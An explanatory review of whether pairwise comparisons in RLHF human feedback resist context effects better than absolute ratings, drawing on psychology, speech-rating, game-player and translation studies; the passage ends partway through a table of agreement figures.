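# How comparisons, rankings, ratings and demonstrations respond to context in human feedback

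## The feedback formats and the claim that comparisons resist context

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of how well the systems behave. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as answering a question helpfully or tidying a room to its owner's taste. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to predict how favourably people would judge a new output. The system then trains against those predictions, which it can get far more often than judgments from people.

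People can give feedback in several formats. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and a rater reads the answer. She could give it an absolute rating, which is a score for one item on a fixed scale, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. She could read a second answer and say which is better (a comparison), or put four answers in order from best to worst (a ranking). She could write the answer the chatbot should have given (a demonstration). Or she could comment in free text, perhaps saying that the advice is sound but that hot water will shrink the wool.

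A context effect is a change in a judgment caused by something other than the item judged. A rater may rate an answer differently because she is tired, or because she has just read three bad answers that make this one look good. Ratings do move with the items around them. RLHF researchers often claim that comparisons are less sensitive to context than absolute ratings, because the second item in a comparison gives the rater a reference point.

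### From judgments to a reward model

Training a reward model on absolute ratings is ordinary regression. The model predicts a score for each answer, and training minimizes the squared difference between its predictions and the raters' scores. If a rater gave an answer 4 points and the model predicts 3.2, that answer adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the total error. How the raters use the scale therefore directly affects what the model learns. If they score everything a point lower on Mondays, the model is trained to match those lower scores just as it is trained to match the rest.

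A comparison supplies no number to copy, only the fact that someone preferred A to B. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item one score, r, and derives the odds of each comparison from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A an 88% chance and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and training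 pushes the two scores closer together.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction. The reward model can therefore learn from comparisons how much better or worse an answer is than others, but it cannot learn how good the answer is in absolute terms.

The remaining formats need some conversion. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a developer can train on those. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that numerical ratings also imply an order and hence a set of pairs, but pairs alone are not enough to recover the ratings. Demonstrations can be treated as comparisons too, if one assumes that the person prefers the demonstrated behaviour to everything else the system might have done. Free text needs an extra step of interpretation. Metz,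 Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a sentiment classifier, which turns each remark into −1, 0 or +1. This discards nearly all the content of a remark about hot water and wool.

### Why comparisons became the standard

Much of the current practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. They could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that raters couldn't compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary training on the true score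 in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which raters gave in under an hour. Demonstrations would have been difficult, since few people can steer such a robot through a backflip.

The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons, especially in the robotics tasks. They gave no figures for this. They did test both kinds of training signal, but with synthetic labels from a program that knew each clip's true score and reported either that score or which of two clips scored higher. In the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better. The researchers thought this was likely because the true scores varied greatly in size, which made them hard to fit by regression. In the Atari games, where they had reduced the scores to little more than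 positive or negative, neither signal was consistently better.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that comparisons are an easy signal to learn from. It involved no human raters, so it can't show whether people's comparisons change less than their ratings when circumstances change. The 2017 paper's evidence for that is the researchers' experience with their raters, which deserves some weight but is hard to check.

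Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error. The plain Bradley–Terry formula implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one clip is far better, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

Comparisons then spread so widely that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people now treat RLHF as another name for learning from pairwise preferences.

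### The claim and where it comes from

Metz and colleagues state the claim most fully. They surveyed 141 papers on human feedback and sorted the formats by nine dimensions and seven qualities, including "context independence". One dimension separates absolute from relative feedback. Ratings and demonstrations count as absolute because they concern a single item, while comparisons, rankings and corrections count as relative. The authors concede that someone who scores twenty answers in a row is in a sense judging each against the ones before, but they call feedback "relative" only when the rater sees items explicitly contrasted in one shared setting.

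They also divide context into internal and external. Internal context is what the system records and can model, namely the other items, earlier feedback and the interface. External context is everything that influences the judgment without entering the model, such as the rater's culture or the room she sits in.

They argue that a comparison comes with a reference item that the system has chosen and knows about, so part of the context is controlled from the start. An absolute rating has no such reference, so external context can influence it more. Other contextual factors can still influence the feedback, particularly when it is "formulated more openly", by which they mean roughly that the person chooses the criterion or the form of the answer. They hedge most of these claims (absolute feedback is "potentially" more dependent on context, and other factors "might" have an influence), but they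 describe the stability of relative feedback as generally accepted in the literature.

The argument depends on two properties of a feedback format, whether it includes a reference item and how much freedom it leaves the person. Comparisons do better than ratings on the first property because they include a reference item and ratings don't. The two formats are similar in freedom, since a score from 1 to 5 leaves a person about as little as a choice between A and B. Metz and colleagues expect external factors to affect both formats less than they affect gestures, facial expressions or natural language. A demonstration leaves a lot of freedom and has no reference item, so on this account context should affect it more than the other common formats. Free text also leaves a lot of freedom, but a commenter can add a reference by writing that an answer improves on the previous one.

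Whether context is internal or external depends on what the system records. For example, if the labelling software logs the order in which a rater saw the answers, the reward model can take that order as an input and correct for it, so the order is internal context. If the software doesn't log it, the order is external context. Metz and colleagues recommend recording such circumstances for this reason. How much feedback depends on external context is therefore determined by the record-keeping as well as the format. A developer could give every rating a known reference by printing a sample answer worth 3 points beside the rating scale. With comparisons, fatigue, culture and the rater's reading of the instructions are still external context unless someone measures them.

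The claim has less support than "generally accepted" suggests. For the stability of relative feedback, Metz and colleagues cite only the survey by Wirth and colleagues, whose opening argument for preferences is that they spare the designer from choosing the numbers in a hand-written reward function. In a program that plans cancer treatment, for instance, the death of a patient should carry an infinite penalty, but infinite values break the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. This is a good argument for comparisons, but it would hold even if a rater preferred answer A in the morning and answer B in the afternoon.

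Wirth and colleagues are cautious about the reliability of human judgments. They note that a ranking holds more information than a single comparison, but that it is unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably. They report one encouraging result from combining preferences with numerical scores, in which a robot learned to hand a bottle to a person, and ask for more experiments with human subjects. They also describe something close to a context effect within comparisons. If two recordings start from different situations, a rater may prefer one because of its more favorable start rather than what the robot did. They knew of no algorithm that could deal with this in practice. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the same complication, since their clips generally began from different states, but still got good results.

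The citation for the point about openness is *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), a position paper without experiments by Lindner and El-Assady, who later co-wrote the 2024 framework. They argue that RLHF researchers model people too simply, and that feedback depends on when and where people give it and on the norms around them. For example, a doctor might weigh information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant. They list as open research questions which parts of this social context affect feedback and what role cultural differences play. They do not argue that more open formats let in more context, and their reasoning applies to comparisons as much as to comments.

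The link between openness and context is thus best read as a conjecture by Metz and colleagues, who give a reason for a similar claim. They expect two demonstrations by the same person to vary more than two choices between the same pair of clips, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast range of possible behaviours. The same reasoning can be extended to comments. Writing a comment involves more decisions than picking A or B, such as what to mention and how bluntly, and circumstances can affect each one. This reasoning is plausible, but it needs data to support it.

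*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar claim. It argues that feedback on a single item lacks grounding, so the person must work hard to stay consistent. Such absolute feedback usually has a hidden baseline, the behaviour that the rater has come to expect from the system (feedback can indeed change with what the learner can currently do). In a comparison, the baseline is explicit and easier to control. The survey therefore concludes that comparisons reduce bias, inconsistency and subjectivity, citing a 2015 paper by Yannakakis and Martínez. The survey is not fully independent support, since its scheme for describing feedback builds on an earlier version of the framework by Metz and colleagues. It also notes that each comparison conveys little information, and that reward models trained only on comparisons are prone to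 attribute an answer's success to the wrong feature.

### Three things context can do to a score

Whether the reference item protects a comparison depends on what the context does. A simple formula helps to tell the cases apart:

rating = a + b × quality + noise

Quality is what the rater would report under standard conditions. Context sets a and b, and noise is the random variation. Suppose two answers have qualities 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and a person compares them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, where each answer's score is a + b × quality.

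| Context | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Predicted preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (a = 0, b = 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Stricter (a = −1, b = 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Flatter (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

A change in a is a scale shift, which raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. The difference between the two ratings stays at 2 and the predicted preference stays at 88%, so the claim that comparisons resist context holds exactly in this case. The same shift can cause serious errors when ratings come from separate sessions. If a rater scores the better answer on a strict day (a = −1.5) and the worse one on a generous day (a = +1), the scores are 4.5 and 5, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

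Subtracting one rating from the other also removes the term a when the same person rates both answers in the same sitting, so comparisons are not strictly necessary. The protection comes from judging both items under the same conditions, which a comparison requires and a rating task only allows.

The value of a also has to be the same for both items. If the answer on the left of the screen gets a half-point bonus, the difference in the example becomes 2.5 when the better answer is on the left and 1.5 when it is on the right, and the predicted preference becomes 92% or 82%. A comparison can therefore introduce a context effect that doesn't arise when a single answer is rated. Randomly swapping the positions balances out this effect over many pairs, but not within a single pair.

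A change in b is a scale stretch, which widens or narrows the gaps between scores. Halving b leaves the better answer ahead but lowers the predicted preference from 88% to 73%. In a pool of comparisons drawn half from each setting, people choose the better answer about 81% of the time, so a reward model trained on the pool learns a gap of about 1.4 points, which is right for neither setting. This matters little to a developer who only wants the better of two answers. It matters more to one who trains a chatbot to maximize the reward and has to balance it against other goals, because that training also depends on the size of the gaps.

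The third case arises only when answers are judged on more than one quality. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while answer B scores 5 and 7. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3 values A at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and B at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6. The predicted probability that she picks A is 71%. If the context shifts her weights to 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because the question came from someone in distress, A drops to 5.0, B rises to 6.2, and the probability that she picks A falls to 23%.

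This is a change of weights, which affects the two answers differently, so no reference item cancels it. It affects both ratings and comparisons. It may not be an error, since the warmer answer might serve a distressed person better. It becomes a problem when the raters' context differs from the users' and the reward model has no record of the difference. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer will then average over the two sets of weights and favor a compromise that may suit neither group.

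The claim that comparisons resist context is correct for scale shifts that affect both items equally, partly correct for scale stretches, and wrong for changes of weights. We cannot determine by arithmetic how often each occurs among real raters.

### Reliability and validity

Experiments on the question mostly measure agreement. Intra-rater reliability is how well a person's judgments agree when she judges the same item again, say a month later. Inter-rater reliability is how well different people's judgments of the same items agree. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a strict rater and a lenient one may each repeat their own scores perfectly but never give the same score as each other. This scale shift between people lowers the agreement of their ratings but does not change their comparisons.

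Raw percentages of agreement mislead, above all across formats. Two people who choose at random between A and B agree half the time, but two people who pick at random from five points agree only a fifth of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The same raw agreement can give different alphas because chance agreement depends on how often raters choose each option. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and choose A and B equally often overall. Chance would produce about 50% disagreement and the raters show 20%, so alpha is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, which is decent agreement. If they still agree on 80 pairs but nine in ten of all their choices go to A, perhaps because A always came from the stronger chatbot, chance would produce only about 18% disagreement.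 Alpha would then be slightly below zero, meaning no agreement beyond chance.

A high alpha shows that judgments are stable, but they are valid only if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Metz and colleagues list these qualities separately, as "precision" (low variation when someone measures again) and "unbiasedness" (no systematic error). A rater who always picks the longer answer has perfect intra-rater reliability, and ten raters with the same habit also have perfect inter-rater reliability. A chatbot trained with a reward model that learned from them will learn to give needlessly long answers. Metz and colleagues list a bias towards lengthy or expert-sounding text as one that language models can have.

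Context effects can even raise agreement. If the instructions stress a friendly tone, all the raters may give tone more weight, choose answer B in the example above, and reach an alpha close to 1, even though people with wine on their carpets would have put accuracy first. For the same reason, finding that raters agree more on comparisons than on ratings would not by itself show that comparisons are closer to what people want. Seeing answers in pairs might lead all the raters to focus on the same easily compared feature.

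Testing validity requires a standard outside the ratings. Metz and colleagues suggest estimating each rater's bias with a reference set of items whose true value researchers already know. They admit that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. It is easy to imagine a reference set for stain-removal advice, which someone can try on a piece of carpet, but much harder to say what one would contain for letters of condolence.

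## How ratings shift with the surrounding items and the order of presentation

Someone who rates items one at a time still sees other items before and after each one, and these affect her scores. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci worked out a formula for the effect. According to his range-frequency theory, a rating is a weighted average of an item's position in the range of the set and its rank in the set:

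J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's distance from the lowest item, divided by the distance between the lowest and the highest. F is the share of the other items that rank below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. J runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, so the rating on a scale from 1 to 5 is 1 + 4J. Rank matters because people tend to use each point of a scale about equally often, so they spread a crowded group of items over several points.

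Suppose w = 0.5 and an item has a quality of 50. In the set 10, 20, 30, 50, 90, it lies halfway along the range, so R = (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. It ranks above three of the four other items, so F = 0.75. This gives J = 0.625, or a rating of 3.5. In the set 10, 50, 70, 80, 90, R is still 0.5, but the item ranks above only one of the other four, so F = 0.25, J = 0.375 and the rating is 2.5.

| Quality | Rating in the first set | Rating in the second set |
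|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.75 | – |
| 30 | 2.5 | – |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 | – | 3.5 |
| 80 | – | 4.25 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 |

Range and rank both rise with quality, so on this theory the surrounding items never lead a rater to score the worse of two items in the same set higher. But the item of quality 50 in the first set and the item of quality 70 in the second both get 3.5, so a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn that they are equally good. From the first set to the second, the item of quality 50 drops a full point while those of quality 10 and 90 keep their ratings, and the gap between 50 and 90 grows from 1.5 points to 2.5. The effect is therefore neither a pure shift of the scale nor a uniform stretch.

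In Parducci's experiments, people sorted simple material, such as squares of different sizes, into categories from very small to very large. He kept the smallest and largest squares the same and varied how many small or large ones came in between. People put a medium square in a higher category when most of the others were small, as the rank term predicts.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a recent conference abstract, reports a similar effect with colours. Changing how often blue appeared shifted how people sorted colours into categories, and range-frequency theory and a rival theory both predicted the size of the shift. The experimenters also measured perceived similarity with triplets of colours, without asking for categories. Perceived similarity changed when 90% of the colours, rather than half, came from one category. This is a reason for caution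 about the claim about comparisons, because the rest of the set influenced judgments even though each triplet supplies its own reference items.

### Speech ratings in better company

Developers of synthetic speech usually judge a system by its mean opinion score, the average rating from listeners who hear one sample at a time. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how much this score depends on the other systems in the test. In an older test, 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, some of them recordings of natural speech, from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi took the best-rated half, the best quarter and so on down to the top 11, and had 200 new listeners rate these selections, each taking part in only one of the new tests.

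| Systems in the new test | Largest drop from the original score | Rank correlation with the original scores (top 11 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 0.31 |

The system that came last among the top 11 lost 1.28 points on a five-point scale, though its samples were the same as before. Luck in the original test can explain only a small part of this drop, since each original average came from 304 ratings. The systems near the bottom of each test lost the most, while the scores of those at the top barely changed, which is closer to the ratings spreading out than to all of them falling by the same amount. If the new listeners, all native speakers of English, had just been stricter in general, the best systems should have lost points as well.

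The stretch in ratings made small differences easier to detect. The top 11 systems form 55 pairs, and only two of those pairs differed significantly in the original test. In the new test with 93 systems, 11 pairs did, although it collected fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. In the test with 11 systems, 25 pairs did.

The falling rank correlations are only weak evidence that the surrounding systems can reverse an order, which is impossible under range-frequency theory. The original order of these systems was mostly due to chance because their scores were so close. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order.

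Taken literally, the theory also predicts that the worst of 11 excellent systems will score 1. Listeners did give many 1s in the narrowest test, though nobody had given these systems a 1 in the original test. But listeners still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. Presumably they also had voices from outside the test in mind.

Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They warn that the three tests differed in almost every respect, but suspect that its scores fell because the competing systems had improved. If a company collected ratings of its chatbot every few months, each time alongside newer models, its older and newer ratings would likewise be on different scales, and the company could not tell this from the ratings alone.

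Giving raters a fixed reference does not always stop their scores from shifting with the surrounding items. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment with MUSHRA, a format in which listeners hear several systems together with a reference recording and one or more "anchor" samples. The scores depended on whether the test contained more good or more poor samples, even though the anchors stayed the same.

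*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people's ratings made a humiliating prank look as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or worse. This happens because a label such as "very wrong" has no fixed meaning. Someone who rates a prank may be comparing it with other pranks, just as a dog can be big for a house pet and small for a mammal. The result disappeared with magnitude estimation, in which people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. Switching to magnitude estimation also led to essentially the opposite conclusion from that of a recent study of "moral luck", the question of how much blame should depend on chance outcomes.

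This partly supports the argument that Metz and colleagues make for comparisons, because a known reference item helps, at least when raters would otherwise imagine very different ones. But the benefit isn't limited to comparisons, since magnitude estimation still produces a number for each act. The MUSHRA result suggests that the benefit is only partial when raters also hear many other items.

### Neighbours and positions

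Range-frequency theory treats the set as a whole, but the judgment of an item can also depend on the one next to it. Psychologists call this effect contrast when the judgment moves away from the neighbouring item, as when a decent answer seems poor after an excellent one, and assimilation when it moves towards the neighbouring item.

According to Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, ratings move toward a neighbouring item when people include it in their picture of the thing they are judging (assimilation), and away from it when they use it as a standard (contrast). In their experiment, people reminded of politicians involved in scandals judged politicians in general as less trustworthy, but other individual politicians as more trustworthy, than people who were not reminded.

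Whether items appear together or one after another can also determine which effect occurs. Parducci and two colleagues found in the 1980s that an unattractive face got lower ratings after attractive faces but higher ratings next to one, while the attractive face's rating stayed the same. If ratings of chatbot answers shift in the same way, showing two answers side by side would narrow the gap between their ratings. The reference item in a comparison would then protect the judgment from some outside influences but also influence it.

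An item's position in a long list also affects its rating. *Battery Order Effects on Relative Ratings in Likert Scales* (2017), a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined surveys about payment methods from 2012 to 2014. Each survey contained blocks of items, called batteries, that people rated on the same scale, with the order of items varying from person to person. The farther an item came after another, the more likely a person was to rate it lower than the earlier one. The effect appeared in all three years and was large enough to bias comparisons between groups that had seen different orders.

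Scores seem to have fallen as raters moved down the list, so the difference between two ratings from one person in one sitting can still favour the earlier item. Random ordering averages this drift out in a large sample. Shorter batteries might also reduce it, though according to the report, the order of the batteries could then have its own effects.

Order can also change how far apart two ratings are. *Reluctance to Downplay* describes seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged pairs of wrongs. People condemned the worse wrong much more strongly than the lesser one if they judged the lesser one first. If they judged the worse one first, the difference was smaller, and they often condemned both equally. In one such test, described in an earlier poster on this work by Geiser, Silver and Small (2022), 1,168 people rated the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis C.K. and the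 film producer Harvey Weinstein in one order or the other.

The title of the paper suggests that this happens because people don't want to appear to excuse the lesser wrong. Range-frequency theory doesn't include this social motive, but it might well also affect raters who check chatbot answers for harm. A rater who has just given a dangerous answer the lowest score may hesitate to score a merely careless one much higher.

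### Games rated and compared by the same players

None of these experiments tests whether comparisons would have done better. Testing that requires the same people to judge the same things in both formats. Yannakakis and Hallam did this with two groups of game players in *Rating vs. Preference* (2011).

The first group was 76 children aged 8 to 10, who played 90-second versions of a game called Bug-Smasher on interactive floor tiles. The versions differed in speed and in how widely the bugs were spread. After each game, the child rated how much fun it had been on a thermometer-like scale up to 10, in steps of half a point. After each pair, the child said which game had been more fun. The children played each pair in both orders, so the researchers could see whether their answers depended on the game or on its position.

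The test for order effects counts how often a child favoured the first game both times (K) and how often the second game both times (J). The order effect is (K − J)/N, where N is the number of cases with clear answers in both orders. For ratings it was −0.381, which was significant (p = 0.0097), so children tended to rate the second game higher. For comparisons it was −0.102, which was not significant. The share of cases in which a child favoured the same position both times, (K + J)/N, was 0.476 for ratings and 0.338 for comparisons.

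These figures favour comparisons, but the sample is small. The two published values for ratings fit 21 cases. In nine, the game played second got the higher rating both times; in one, the game played first did; and in the other eleven, the same game got the higher rating in both orders. This split also reproduces the published p-value. Yannakakis and Hallam did not test whether the order effects differed between the two formats, and with so few cases the gap between −0.381 and −0.102 could be chance. The formats also treated ties differently. Children could give two games the same rating, and the analysis dropped those pairs, but they had no "equal" option when choosing between games.

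The second group consisted of 36 adults aged 21 to 47, who each played eight rounds of Maze-Ball, a computer game about collecting tokens in a maze, with different camera settings. They reported seven feelings, including fun, anxiety and boredom, on a five-point scale and through comparisons that allowed "equally" and "neither". Here the results were mixed:

| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
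| Children: order effect | −0.381 | −0.102 |
| Children: answers that followed position | 0.476 | 0.338 |
| Adults, all feelings: order effect | −0.090 | −0.112 |
| Adults, all feelings: answers that followed position | 0.309 | 0.353 |

Neither ratings nor comparisons had a significant overall order effect among the adults, and ratings were slightly more consistent than comparisons. But effects in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figure. For example, adults tended to rate the second game as more fun but the first as more challenging. Yannakakis and Hallam report significant order effects in the ratings of four feelings (fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation) and in none of the comparisons. The average size of the effect per feeling, ignoring direction, was about 0.25 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. Small samples inflate such averages, and this one had only 56 valid pairs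 of games, or fewer after excluding those with equal answers.

The two formats mostly agreed. Among the children, the correlation between the order implied by the ratings and the stated preference was 0.857, where 1 means that they always matched. Among the adults, it ranged from 0.619 for anxiety to 0.925 for fun. But the formats were not independent. Players rated each game straight after playing it and made the comparison later, so someone who remembered their ratings could pick the game with the higher one. The researchers point out that their procedure also gave players twice as much practice with ratings and that comparisons demanded more memory, both of which should have helped the ratings.

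### The case against ratings

Yannakakis returned to the subject with Héctor Martínez in *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), the short review that Kaufmann and colleagues cite in support of comparisons. It reports no new experiments. It argues that researchers who study how people use computers should replace ratings with rankings, including comparisons of two items. It also argues that researchers who already have ratings should convert each person's ratings into a ranking.

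For order effects, the review by Kaufmann and colleagues relies largely on the study of the game players. It describes the study as finding greater inconsistency and significant order effects in ratings "across two different datasets". This overstates the findings, since the adults' ratings were slightly more consistent than their comparisons and had no significant order effect overall. The review's evidence on order effects is therefore mostly 21 cases from a children's game and a mixed result from 36 adults. It has other evidence for rankings, including work on emotion annotation and on models that predict feelings, but little more on order effects.

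Its argument about differences between people is stronger. Two people who find a device equally easy to use may describe it differently, one as "very easy" and the other as "extremely easy". Such differences can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality, one rater gave the extreme scores 1 and 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. Raters' comparisons agreed more closely with the group's order (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 per rater) than their ratings did (0.71 to 0.87). The advantage is modest, though, and a developer can remove some differences in scale use by standardizing each rater's scores.

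Differences in scale use can also mask a deeper disagreement. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses the scores of three people who rated 290 items from each of eight text-generating systems. Their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, practically chance level. Scale use alone does not seem to explain this, because the ordinary correlation between two raters, which ignores differences in level and spread, was only 0.17 or 0.18. The raters also favoured such different systems that no winner could be identified. This looks more like a change of weights than a scale shift, and the same disagreement would probably have appeared in comparisons.

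Other evidence suggests that the format often has little effect on the final order. Sageder (2019), in *Comparing Likert Scales and Condorcet Ranking*, compared ordinary rating scales with a voting method that ranks one option above another if most people prefer it. Both gave similar rankings, which agreed in part with an objective measure of performance. In a small check for *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a collection of videos for testing how well AI systems understand emotion, scores inferred from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with existing average ratings. These results don't refute the 2015 review's criticism of individual bias, because averaging over many people removes much of that bias. They suggest that ratings remain useful when many people rate the same set.

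### Whether the steps of a scale are equal

The review's broadest objection is that ratings are ordered categories, not numbers. Nobody knows whether the step from "moderately" to "fairly" is as large as the step from "fairly" to "extremely", but averaging treats them as equal. Suppose one chatbot gets two ratings of 4 and another gets a 3 and a 5. Both average 4, but the second chatbot is better if the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the step from 3 to 4, and worse if it is smaller.

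Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales and analysed such data treated the scale points as equally spaced. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real effects and reverse the order of two groups. An analyst who treats ratings as numbers has no sure way to notice these errors. They recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that a person has a continuous impression of quality and picks a category according to which thresholds the impression exceeds. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can differ in size.

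Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared an ordered-probit model with the conventional model, which treats ratings as interval data, for evaluations of computer-generated text. They simulated experiments with raters and texts modelled on six real datasets, and counted how often each model detected a difference they had built in. The ordered-probit model always did better, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the conventional model with 100. However, the simulated ratings were generated by an ordered-probit model, which gave that method an advantage.

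In 2010, Geoffrey Norman published the best-known defence of the usual practice of applying standard tests, such as comparisons of averages, to ratings. He cited studies going back to the 1930s in which these tests gave reliable answers even when the data violated their assumptions, and concluded that researchers could use them on ratings without fear of "getting the wrong answer". A later simulation, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, found that these tests had clear advantages over those that use only ranks, though they had modestly less power than with continuous measurements. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that statistical tests rarely assume anything about equal steps, so researchers should check the assumptions that the tests do make.

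The review replies to Norman that robust tests don't correct for order effects or personal scales. This is correct, but the reply concedes that the numbers themselves may be less of a problem than the review suggests. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that both sides miss a more basic issue. In its invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. The students are sadder on average, but more Marines (30) than students (20) answer "always". No single summary, whether based on averages or ranks, describes this difference.

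Norman was defending tests of whether two groups differ, whereas a reward model trained by regression on ratings learns the size of every gap. If raters hardly ever give a 5, the step from 4 to 5 may stand for a large improvement that the model counts as one point. Training on comparisons avoids the assumption that steps are equal but depends on the one built into the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who has only ratings could train on them with an ordered-probit model that learns separate thresholds for each rater. This would handle both unequal steps and personal scales if each person rates enough items.

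### Emotions as changes

Emotion researchers have gone furthest in favoring relative judgments. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2017) questioned the standard practice of asking people to give the intensity of an emotion an absolute value. Later studies often have people watch a video and turn a mouse wheel up or down as the feeling rises or falls. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and researchers use only the changes.

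In *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn better from changes in ratings than from their levels. On two hours of game videos, for which 20 people had used a wheel to record their engagement, models that used changes did best on both measures of accuracy. On recorded conversations in French, which six people had scored on a scale from −1 to 1, these models did best at predicting whether an emotion rose or fell, but not at predicting its level. So the format of the original judgments seems to matter, and the advantage of using changes is clearest when the task is to predict changes.

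A more practical use of relative changes is to save people work. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) trained a model on relative changes to find the moments in a game recording where a player's excitement probably shifted. Players then annotated only those moments, and the software filled in the rest. The model found these moments better than one that predicted absolute levels. In a study with 25 participants, the method reduced mental and physical workload and raised people's confidence in their annotations without lowering annotation quality.

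Relative judgments don't guarantee agreement, however. Pinitas (2026), in *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, compared two tasks that used the same mouse-wheel software. In one, 20 people tracked the intensity of a colour or the pitch of a sound, and those who recorded more changes agreed more with the majority. In the other, five researchers tracked how engaging a game video was, and those who recorded more changes agreed less. Some of the negative link is automatic, since anyone who records more changes has more chances to depart from the majority, but this was also true in the colour and pitch task, where the link was positive.

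The videos were also more complex than the colours and sounds, and five people is a very small group, so Pinitas claims only an association. His explanation is that people share a standard for whether a sound is getting higher, but each person has their own for whether a game is getting more engaging. Asking about changes removes the need for a common zero point on the scale, but people can still disagree about what they are measuring.

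## Translations scored from 1 to 5 or compared in pairs

The studies of game players and speech samples end with the judgments, but a developer also wants to know which format yields the better reward model and the better system. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) studied both formats, from the human judgments to a trained translation system. In an earlier project, Kreutzer, Riezler and others had tried to improve translations of product titles in online shopping with 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale. The results were disappointing, and they suspected that the ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

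For the new experiment, two versions of a translation system translated sentences from German TED talks into English. One version had learned from general text, and the researchers had adapted the other to talks. They kept the 400 sentences for which the two translations were similar in length but differed most in quality by an automatic score. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen other students saw them in pairs and chose the one they preferred or answered "no preference". A quarter of the material appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether each rater gave the same answer both times.

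| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Standardized ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Same rater, second time | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |

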